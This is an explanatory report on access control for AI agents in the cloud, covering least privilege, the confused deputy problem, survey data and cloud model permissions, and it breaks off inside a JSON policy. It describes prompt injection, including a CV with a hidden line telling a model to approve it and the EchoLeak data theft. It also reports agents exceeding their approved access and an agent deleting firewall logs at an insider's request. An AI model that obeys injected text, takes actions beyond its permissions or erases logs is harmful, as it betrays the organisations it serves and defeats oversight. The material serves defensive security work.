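# Identity and access management for generative AI systems in the cloud

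## How cloud permissions work and what generative AI changes

Identity and access management (IAM) is the branch of computer security that covers who or what may use a computer system and what each may do there. Customers of cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft control the computing and storage they rent almost entirely through network requests, which the provider's IAM service checks against rules the customer sets. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code after training on large datasets, often run on the same clouds under the same rules. Many now also take actions. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by querying a database or paying out money. The permissions behind those steps determine how much harm a mistake, a stolen credential or misleading text can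 cause.

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent in the cloud to handle customer support tickets. The agent can read tickets, search 50,000 internal documents, look up orders, and issue refunds. Issuing refunds moves money. The other three functions only retrieve information, but the orders contain names and addresses, and the documents were not meant for customers.

### Authentication and authorization

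Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the "unit of accountability". In the cloud, a principal can be any person, program or agent that the system can identify and grant permissions to. Its entitlements are the permissions it holds, each for a given action on a given resource.

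*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, uses an airline as an example. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights in that clerk's charge. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both clerks can log in correctly, and they differ only in what they are authorized to do. Similarly, an AI agent that an attacker has misled still has genuine credentials and passes authentication, so only a limit on what it may do can stop its request.

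### One request through the check

Suppose the invented retailer runs its systems on AWS and the agent needs the record of one order. The agent's software sends a request, and AWS's *How IAM works* lists what comes with it:

- the principal, here the identity under which the support agent runs, together with its policies
- the action, here reading one item
- the resource, here the orders table
- environment data, such as the sender's network address and the time
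- data about the resource, such as the table's name or a tag on it

AWS compares all this with the customer's policies. A policy, as AWS's *Identity and Access Management* explains, specifies who may take which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. A condition might restrict a permission to requests after a certain date. The comparison then follows a few rules, which AWS (2025) sets out in order:

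1. The answer starts as no. If no policy mentions the request, it fails. This is default deny.
2. AWS looks through every applicable policy for a statement that forbids the request. A single explicit deny is final, whatever the other policies allow.
3. Some policies set ceilings and grant nothing themselves. They can cover a whole organisation, one role or one session. Where a ceiling exists, it must generally permit the request too.
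4. Some policy on the principal or on the resource must explicitly allow the request.

The agent can read an order because a policy lets it read the orders table, but it can't delete the order because no policy mentions deletion. If an administrator had once given the agent permission to read every table, it could also read the payroll table, unless the retailer had another policy denying the agent any table with a payroll tag, since a deny overrides an allow.

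An explicit deny is also sturdier than an omission. Within a single AWS account, a policy on a resource can grant access directly to a running session, and the absence of that permission from the role's own policy or its ceiling does not then block the request. An explicit deny does. For anything the agent must never do, the retailer should therefore write the prohibition down. (The account's root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with a new account, is an exception to default deny, which is a good reason to run nothing under it.)

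The practice of denying access by default predates the cloud. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, explain that a legitimate user soon complains if administrators forget to grant a permission, but if administrators work from a list of prohibitions and forget one, everything keeps working and the hole may go unnoticed.

A person signs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. A program can't use a phone, and anyone who can read its code can read a password stored there, so cloud platforms offer programs other ways to identify themselves. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than to a particular person. Google's cloud uses that term, while AWS relies mostly on roles. When the retailer's agent takes on its role, AWS issues temporary credentials and opens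 a session, which it treats as the principal in later requests. The retailer can attach a further policy to the session to narrow the role for one job.

Programs often carry their permissions in an access token, a digital pass that states what its holder may do and usually expires. Saltzer and Schroeder already described similar systems, in which each principal keeps a set of unforgeable "tickets", one for each object it may use. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. An agent can have its own credentials. It can also exchange a user's token for one with narrower permissions and pass that to another agent.

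### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offer eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most in access control for AI. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should hold only the permissions needed for the current job. They argue first that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. It also shortens investigations of misused permissions, because there are fewer programs to examine.

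OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its 2025 list of risks for language models. An agent recommends purchases to customers from a product database. It needs to read the products table, but it does not need access to other tables or the ability to insert, change or delete anything. The entry sets this limit in the database's own permissions for the identity that the agent's tool uses to connect. An instruction telling the agent to leave other tables alone would not be a permission.

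The second principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Designers should also be suspicious of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to the invented retailer's. An organisation deploys an agent to sort support tickets and fetch account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing that component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on authorization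 decisions made at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and can then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Least privilege would have limited what the attacker could steal, and complete mediation would have given the organisation a chance to refuse each call.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

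A permission check can work as designed and still allow a harmful action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user chose the billing file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

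The compiler is the confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate power by someone who lacks that power. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy favours capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that the compiler writes the user's output only with authority the user has supplied. Hardy worked for a company whose operating system ran on capabilities and so had an interest in this remedy, but the diagnosis does not depend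 on it.

The code in the story that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the operators added the licence. An agent can become unsafe in the same way. Suppose the invented retailer's agent at first only read tickets and drafted replies for staff. A ticket demanding an undeserved refund could, at worst, lead to a bad draft. Once the retailer adds the refund permission, the same ticket can lead to a payment. The customer can't issue refunds, but the agent can, so the payment service receives a valid request from a valid principal.

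Attackers usually confuse a language model deputy through prompt injection, which is text in the model's input, often inside a document or message, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, submits a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

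The title refers to an older fault, SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one from all of them. Developers can train models to favour the developers' instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could change its operating system so that the compiler specified whose authority it was using, but nobody has an equivalent fix for a language model.

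This argument is based on how present models work, and it might not apply to a different design. So far the developers' own assessments agree with it. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means talking people into things. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases may miss such attacks. SC Media reported that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list.

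### What needs permissions in a cloud AI system

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into language models, memory and tools, which work in an outside environment. A cloud deployment adds the systems that train and serve the model. Each part needs its own permissions.

| Part | What it is | What can happen if access is too wide |
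|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | The network address where programs send prompts and receive answers | Outsiders use the model at the owner's expense |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the model | Someone copies the model or replaces it with an altered one |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Someone reads private records or plants false ones |
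| Document index | A searchable version of stored documents | A user receives passages from files that the user could not open |
| Memory | What the agent keeps from earlier steps or conversations | One customer's details turn up in another's conversation |
| Tools | Functions that read or change other systems | The agent deletes or pays where it only needed to read |
| Agent runtime | The program that calls the model and runs the tools | Whoever controls it can use all the agent's credentials |

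The document index supports retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches stored documents and gives the results to a model to use in its answer. Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data services.

The model only produces output. When the invented support agent issues a refund, the model writes a short structured text that names the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The runtime reads that text, attaches a credential and sends a request to the payment service. Before the payment is made, a policy enforcement point, which is a component outside the model, can check each request and allow or block it. This component may be the cloud's own permission check, a gateway in front of the tools, or code in the payment service. It has to apply fixed rules to the request rather than rely on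 the model's judgment.

### Where agents differ from ordinary software

In conventional software, programmers largely set the sequence of operations in advance. Kim and colleagues describe an agent as able to decide its sequence at run time, based on the task and whatever is in its input. An auditor can list the kinds of request an ordinary refund program makes by reading its code, but the only dependable list for an agent is its permissions. Reach, meaning everything a principal could read, change or delete if misused, is therefore a better guide to the danger than a record of what the agent usually does.

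Agents also read text from people nobody has vetted. OpenAI warns that a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Once such text is in the model's input, it can influence any output, including the next tool call. Kim and colleagues call this unconstrained data flow and contrast it with ordinary programs, where programming languages and access controls regulate where data goes. They cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document in a business email led an assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without any action by the user.

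Agents can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale than a person, because they are meant to run without constant human attention and one agent may serve thousands of people. An agent that accepts a false story can issue a refund on every ticket that repeats it, at any hour, whereas a colleague may notice a clerk's mistake after one refund. Developers are also tempted to give an agent that serves many people a single identity that covers them all. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and OWASP describes a document tool that serves one user at a time but connects through an account with access to every user's files. With such an account, the underlying system cannot identify which user a request is for, so any separation between users depends on the agent.

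Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions of flexibility and argue that risk generally grows with each. On their scale, the invented retailer's agent is at the most flexible level for input, since any customer can write a ticket, and for actions, since it can change things outside itself. It is less flexible in its tools, because it has a small, known set. The retailer can do little to restrict the input without closing its support desk, but it can do a good deal to limit what the agent may reach after reading a ticket.

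### Permissions that do not depend on the model

If any text can steer the model, and the model's choices are open-ended, a safeguard that depends on the model behaving well will fail when it is most needed. Permissions must therefore hold even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. David C similarly asks designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain the system with safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model. OWASP tells developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the requests, and to apply complete mediation there. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its 2026 list, Steve Wilson, the list's founder and an executive at the security company Exabeam, also advises assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled.

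We can apply the standard to the invented retailer by imagining that an attacker has replaced the model and can call the same four functions. In a careless design, the attacker can read all 50,000 documents, look up any customer's address, and refund any order. Instructing the model to discuss only the customer's own order doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can ignore the instruction. A rule in the order service does help, provided the service identifies the customer from their login. If it accepts a customer number written by the model, the attacker can write a different one. Similarly, a limit on refunds works only if the payment service enforces it, because the attacker can ignore a limit that exists only in the prompt.

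Models resist many attacks and filters catch others. These defences are worth having because they make successful attacks rarer, but some attacks may still succeed on a system that handles tickets all day. The defences do not reduce what a successful attack can reach.

The more serious objection is that an agent with less access is less useful. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, while the retailer's agent handles a ticket, it could do only what the customer can do, which is view that customer's orders and ask for a refund. A fixed rule in the payment service or a member of staff would decide whether to grant the refund. This would be somewhat slower, and the retailer would still pay some refunds to customers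 who lie convincingly within the rules, since a permission check cannot separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones. How much of that loss to accept is a business decision.

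## Deciding how much access to allow and finding what already exists

An agent's access is easiest to limit before any is granted. In joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They warned against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggested that organisations consider other remedies for repetitive work before using an agent, including dropping a process that adds little value.

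The invented retailer might find that many customers who open tickets only want to know where their parcel is, which an order-status page can show without a model. Issuing refunds moves money and looking up orders reveals addresses, so neither task is obviously low-risk and non-sensitive. On a strict reading of the advice, the agent could sort tickets and draft replies, and staff would do the rest.

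### The privilege risks behind the advice

The agencies worry about agents that hold too much access and about attackers who pose as agents. They use "privilege compromise" for any case where an agent gains more access than its function needs, including through careless configuration with no attacker involved. Privilege compromise can start with an overly broad grant or a role the agent inherits by accident. It can also spread, because if one agent fully trusts another, whoever takes over the second can affect the first.

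The guidance's main scenario is a hypothetical agent that manages procurement approvals and writes to vendors. The fixes in the table come from recommendations elsewhere in the guidance.

| Step in the scenario | Permission error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files | The grant exceeds the task | Limit the agent to the minimum its task requires |
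| The organisation evaluates permissions only at initial deployment | Nobody rechecks an old decision | Check identity and authorization on each request |
| Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output | They trust it without checking | Authenticate calls between agents and put strict limits on handoffs |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the workflow and inherits the agent's privileges | A minor component can use major permissions | Allow only approved tool versions and verify them regularly |
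| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and no alert goes off | One identity can complete a high-impact action alone | Require a person's approval before such actions |

Investigators notice the last step late because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, which makes the audit log entries look legitimate. The tool was low-risk only in that its own job was minor, so anyone classifying components by risk would need to look at the permissions each one can borrow.

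In a second scenario, no component is compromised. An organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The operating system allows the deletion because the agent is authorised to make it. This is another confused deputy, and the organisation could prevent it by checking the requester's rights and limiting the agent's write access to the files that patches change. The agencies separately recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs.

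### The case for wider use

Other bodies, including the US standards agency NIST, start from the benefits of agents and treat access control as the way to obtain them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project whose aims include resources for "more rapid adoption of agentic technology", consistent with risk management. Industry groups take a similar view in their comments to NIST, which appear in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They ask for "principled, technology-neutral, and risk-based guidance" so that innovation can continue in line with security and public trust, and they warn that rules which rarely change will fall behind the technology.

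Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, puts the argument more bluntly in a press release (Teleport, 2026): "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." Teleport profits if customers agree, but many of the security leaders it surveyed did report benefits from AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 66% had seen faster incident investigations and 71% better documentation. These are the impressions of people whose organisations had already adopted AI, and nobody measured what they would have lost by banning it from sensitive tasks.

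Everyone in this debate wants narrow permissions, but they disagree about whether these can make a sensitive task acceptable. Suppose the invented retailer's payment service refuses any refund over $30 and stops issuing refunds when the day's total reaches $600. The retailer can then lose at most $600 a day, whatever the model does, and may reasonably call that low-risk. A limit on address look-ups reduces how many addresses an attacker can obtain, but the retailer can't recall one that has leaked. The case for wider use is therefore stronger for refunds than for customer records, even though refunds sound more dangerous.

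The agencies leave some room for this. They recommend restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed the first recommendation. They also describe their caution as lasting only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

### Granting access in stages

The agencies recommend phased deployment, an option between refusing an agent and giving it full access. The organisation first allows the agent a small set of actions, perhaps in an isolated test environment, and adds access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. It removes access after a failure. The hypothetical retailer could first let the agent draft replies from tickets, then read the customer's own orders, and later issue small refunds.

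The guidance sets no threshold for moving to the next stage, and a short trial can miss a failure rate that would be serious at full volume. Suppose the agent handles 300 tickets without a harmful action. If each ticket has the same independent probability *p* of causing a harmful action, the probability of a clean trial is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The trial is good evidence against failure rates above 1%, but at 1,000 tickets a day, a 1% rate would mean ten harmful actions a day on average. The calculation also assumes that later tickets resemble those in the trial, and an attacker will try to write tickets that are different.

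Staging can also fail because organisations put off tightening access. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent, "but that day rarely comes." Starting with narrow access avoids this problem, because people who want more have to ask for it.

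### NIST's project and OWASP's list

NIST has not yet published a finished guide on this. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still lists the demonstration project as "planned".

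NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. Since autumn 2026, NIST's pages have used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". NIST is also publishing a series of blog posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in October and covers design principles.

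In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose that the guide cover how to identify agents separately from people, control what they may do, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track where their input came from. They intend to use existing standards where possible, including MCP and OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. They exclude RAG and leave public-facing agents to a possible later phase. Their suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The invented retailer's agent searches documents and serves the public, so the first guide might cover only part of it.

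Booth and colleagues also ask the industry how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In practice, the organisation has to first guess what access the agent needs, then adjust it using records of what the agent does.

OWASP now has a top ten for agentic applications, separate from its list for language models, and the 2026 edition includes an entry on Identity and Privilege Abuse. The entry covers agents that inherit more permissions than their task needs, keep credentials from one task to the next, or trust requests from other agents without checking who originally made them. These faults are hard to see in a diagram of the planned system because they depend on what agents pick up as they run. An organisation that already has agents therefore needs to examine the running system.

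### Taking an inventory

The Five Eyes agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents, in which each identity has its authorized roles. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. Before switching on that last rule, it needs a fairly complete inventory, or it will block useful programs nobody remembered to list. A workable order is:

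1. List the agents, including trials and agents inside products from other companies.
2. List the keys, service accounts and roles that each agent can use.
3. List the connected applications, meaning outside products that staff or administrators have authorized to read mail, files or customer records.
4. Name an owner for each agent and each credential.
5. Compute the effective permissions of each identity.
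6. Compare the permissions granted with those used.

No single source will reveal every agent. Cloud accounts show running services, and code repositories show programs that call a model. Bills may show charges for model calls from a forgotten agent. Staff can tell the team about agents that run on their own computers and may not appear in any cloud account.

The owner should be a person who can decide whether the agent still needs its access. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the use accountable for its outcome, and the security chief accountable for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks an agent with no named owner should not be in production. The agencies describe what can happen without clear ownership in a scenario where several agents approve payments together. Each does a small part, the result is wrong, and scattered logs make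 it hard to tell which part failed or who should be held accountable.

### Computing effective permissions

An identity's effective permissions are what the cloud would actually allow it to do after combining every policy that applies. Reading the policy attached to the agent's role is not enough, because other policies can add to it or take away from it. For one AWS account, a rough formula is

*E* = ((*I* ∩ *C*) ∪ *R*) − *D*

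Here *I* is the set of permissions in the role's own policies, and *C* is what the ceilings allow. *R* is what resources grant directly to the agent's session, within any organisation-wide ceiling. *D* is everything an explicit deny forbids, so it is subtracted last.

An agent can have more access than its direct permissions give it, since it may be able to take on a second role, read a file that contains a key, or start a job that runs under a service role. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents can find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. The team should therefore add the permissions of every identity the agent can use or direct, then check which other identities those can use or direct, and repeat until no new ones appear.

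Suppose the invented retailer's agent has no permission to read the payroll table, but it can start a reporting job and choose which table to report on. The job's service role can read every table, so if the agent can also read finished reports, it can obtain payroll data. None of the three permissions looks alarming alone. The retailer can fix this by giving the job a role limited to the tables it reports on, or by removing the agent's permission to start the job.

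### Comparing granted with used

Suppose the invented retailer's agent has effective permissions for 240 actions and, according to the logs, used 18 of them in the past 90 days. The other 222, or 92.5%, were unused. Because the agent has only four tasks, this strongly suggests that somebody gave it a ready-made role intended for a wider range of work.

The team should first check that the logs record every kind of use. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, does not record reads of individual stored items unless the customer turns that on, so a permission can look unused even though the agent uses it all day. The logs also need to cover a long enough period, because an agent may need some actions only during the January returns season. The agent's owner can usually say which ones. A later section covers removing unused permissions over time.

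A count of actions also says little about how much the agent can reach with each one. More invented figures for the same agent show the difference:

| What the team counts | Within the agent's permissions | Used in 90 days | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 240 | 18 | 92.5% |
| Internal documents | 50,000 | 1,200 | 97.6% |
| Customer orders | 2,000,000 | 9,000 | 99.55% |

If the retailer deletes all 222 unused actions, the agent uses 100% of the actions it has left, but it can still read every document and every order. A report that counts only actions would show no excess access, because "read an order" counts as one used action whether it covers one customer's purchases or two million. The retailer would also have to limit which resources the agent can reach, for example by letting it see only the orders of the customer whose ticket it is handling.

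Some actions also matter much more than others. If one of the 222 lets the agent edit its own policy, that permission matters more than the other 221 together, because the agent could use it to restore the others if they were removed. (The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.) Other permissions matter only in combination. An agent that can both read internal documents and send email to outside addresses can disclose the documents, although a reviewer might approve either permission alone.

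Finally, an agent may not need every action it has used. One of the 18 used actions might be a bulk export that a developer ran once during a test, or a look-up that the agent makes for every ticket because someone wrote its instructions badly. Automatically keeping every action the agent has used would preserve these mistakes, so the comparison serves as a list of questions for the owner.

### What organisations report about their own agents

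Several surveys suggest that few organisations have done this work. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell something that would help with it, and the wording of the questions often affects the results.

The most detailed survey is Baron (2026), *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a report for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the project and helped to write the questionnaire, and CSA's analysts interpreted the answers, according to CSA's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human*. The online survey, held in January 2026, received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points on most of the figures.

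In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish the actions of agents from those of people "very clearly". The headline claim that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell them apart counts everyone else, including those who chose a milder degree of clarity or were unsure. In the same survey, 69% agreed, at least somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. The two results are compatible, but the second is much less alarming.

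Similarly, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). People tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, and security professionals probably think most programs have too much access. Respondents did not have to compare the permissions agents had with the permissions they used.

Baron's more concrete questions are more informative. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% of respondents named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity, and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages count organisations, not agents. They therefore do not show how most agents run, but they suggest that shared and borrowed identities are common. A third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed.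 Only 9% said the identity team was mainly responsible for agents' access, and another 9% said nobody was clearly responsible.

A larger share of respondents reported having no agents at all (18%) than reported having none in production (15%), although an organisation with no agents can't have any in production. Respondents may have understood the questions differently, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few percentage points.

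Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity software and commissioned another CSA survey in September and October 2025, reports that 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of active agents. This is a demanding standard that an organisation with an accurate monthly list would fail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations in a survey with Oasis Security, another vendor in this market, lacked policies for creating AI identities. An organisation without such a policy may not learn that an agent exists until something goes wrong.

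In October 2026, Zorz reported in the trade publication Help Net Security on a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Three in four had experienced at least one AI-related security issue "or warning sign", which can include cases where nobody was harmed. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares each reported that one had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an action nobody had approved. The commentary came from Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems and so has a commercial interest in the emphasis on limiting access.

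As in Baron's survey, fewer respondents claimed visibility when the question was narrower. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action of an agent. Most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only about a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, which put it last among the options. Some of the others may have such definitions but rank two other controls higher.

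Measurements of actual permissions don't rely on people's opinions or memories. Tenable's *Cloud AI Research Report 2026* (2026) uses data from its cloud security product and finds that 18% of organisations have overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can take on. Tenable sells products to fix the problem and chose the definition of "overprivileged", and its customers may not be typical. Even so, an organisation can check its own accounts for the same fault.

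### The claim of 4.5 times fewer incidents

Advocates of least privilege often cite a figure that organisations enforcing it on AI have about 4.5 times fewer security incidents. The figure comes from a Teleport press release of 17 February 2026, based on interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders that Eleven Market Research conducted for the company in December 2025. The "incident rate" was 76% among organisations with over-privileged AI systems and 17% among those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task, a ratio of about 4.5.

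The rate appears to be the share of organisations that had at least one incident, however many they had, so the survey did not find 4.5 times as many incidents. Teleport's overall figure of 59% includes leaders who strongly suspected an incident but had not confirmed one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure covered machine-to-machine communication, compliance automation and incident detection as well as agents.

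The group that was not over-privileged was probably small. If the two groups made up the whole sample and all three percentages used the same definition, about 146 organisations were over-privileged and 59 were not, since those sizes make 76% and 17% average out to 59%. The 17% would then represent about ten organisations, and sampling error alone would allow a true ratio anywhere from about 2.5 to 8. The difference between the groups is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ratio is too uncertain to report as precisely as 4.5.

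In a guide based on the survey, Teleport goes further and writes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". The survey can't show that, because it recorded access and incidents at the same time and from the same people. Other explanations would produce the same pattern:

- Companies that use AI more heavily may grant it more access and also have more opportunities for incidents.
- A well-staffed security team may enforce least privilege and also prevent incidents in a dozen other ways.
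- A leader whose company has just had an incident may conclude from it that the AI had too much access, while a luckier leader with the same permissions calls them adequate.

Teleport says that access scope predicted incidents better than organisational maturity or the sophistication of the AI did. This somewhat weakens the second explanation, to the extent that a questionnaire can measure maturity, but doesn't affect the third.

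Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) also found, from the same interviews, that organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Confident organisations may have more incidents because they deploy more AI. The same could be true of organisations that give AI more access, so the interviews don't establish that greater access causes incidents.

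A company could produce better evidence by narrowing the permissions of some agents, chosen at random, several months before the others, and then using its logs to compare the number of incidents and the damage they did in each group. Measuring damage matters because least privilege mainly limits how much harm an incident can do. With a narrower role, the invented retailer's agent might follow a misleading ticket just as often, but it would expose one customer's orders instead of two million customers'.

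## Restricting who can use, change and copy models

The fictional retailer's support agent needs to use a model to read tickets and choose the next step, but it doesn't need to retrain the model, loosen its safety filter or copy it. Cloud platforms have separate permissions for each of these actions, but many predefined roles combine them, so a developer who picks such a role to get an agent working may grant it all of them.

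### Four separate powers

Calling a model means sending it prompts and receiving answers, which can run up a bill but doesn't change the model. Deploying makes a model available to callers, and fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, so anyone who can do either may be able to change the answers that every customer gets. Someone who controls the safety filters and logging can remove a safeguard or stop prompts and answers from being recorded, without changing the model. Someone with access to the weights or training files can copy the model or the customer records used to train it.

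The table draws mainly on AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock*, Microsoft's role documentation, and Google Cloud's *Access control*. Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several companies, and Foundry is Microsoft's equivalent.

| Power | AWS (Bedrock) | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a model | `bedrock:InvokeModel` | Foundry User role | `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` |
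| Deploy or fine-tune | `bedrock:CreateCustomModelDeployment`, `bedrock:CreateModelCustomizationJob` | Foundry Account Owner deploys; fine-tuning also needs Foundry User | `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`, `aiplatform.customJobs.*` and others |
| Change filters or logging | `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail`, `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Cognitive Services Contributor for Azure OpenAI filters; Azure Monitor permissions for logs | Callers set Gemini's filter thresholds in each request; the project's IAM policy controls audit logs |
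| Copy a model or read training files | `bedrock:CreateModelCopyJob`, `s3:GetObject` | Storage Blob Data Reader for training files | `aiplatform.models.export`, `storage.objects.get` |

Several of these permissions allow more than their names suggest. AWS classifies `InvokeModel` as a "Read" action, the same category as actions that only display settings. An administrator who grants an auditor every Read action in Bedrock also lets the auditor run models at the company's expense.

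On Azure, the main gap is the API key, a password-like string that programs can send instead of logging in. Microsoft's table for Azure OpenAI shows that a Cognitive Services Contributor can't call a model through Entra ID, the company's login service. But the same role can copy the API keys, and a key gives full access regardless of role. Microsoft's example of a custom role meant to "only allow building Agents" also includes permission to list the account's keys. A customer who copies the example should delete that line or switch off key-based access. Foundry Account Owners can also get around a limit on their role. They can't build in a project at first, but they can assign themselves the Foundry User role, which allows it.

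Google's list is the clearest about the difference between using a model and changing one. Sending a prompt takes one permission, while tuning takes fourteen entries, two of which cover whole groups of permissions. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* recommends a custom role with only the prediction permission, which the customer can grant on a single endpoint. The ready-made administrator role includes that permission along with tuning, deployment and model export. (Google renamed Vertex AI in 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), but the permissions still begin with `aiplatform`.)

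### A policy for one model

On AWS, the retailer could give its agent the following policy. The capitalised names and the account number are placeholders.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
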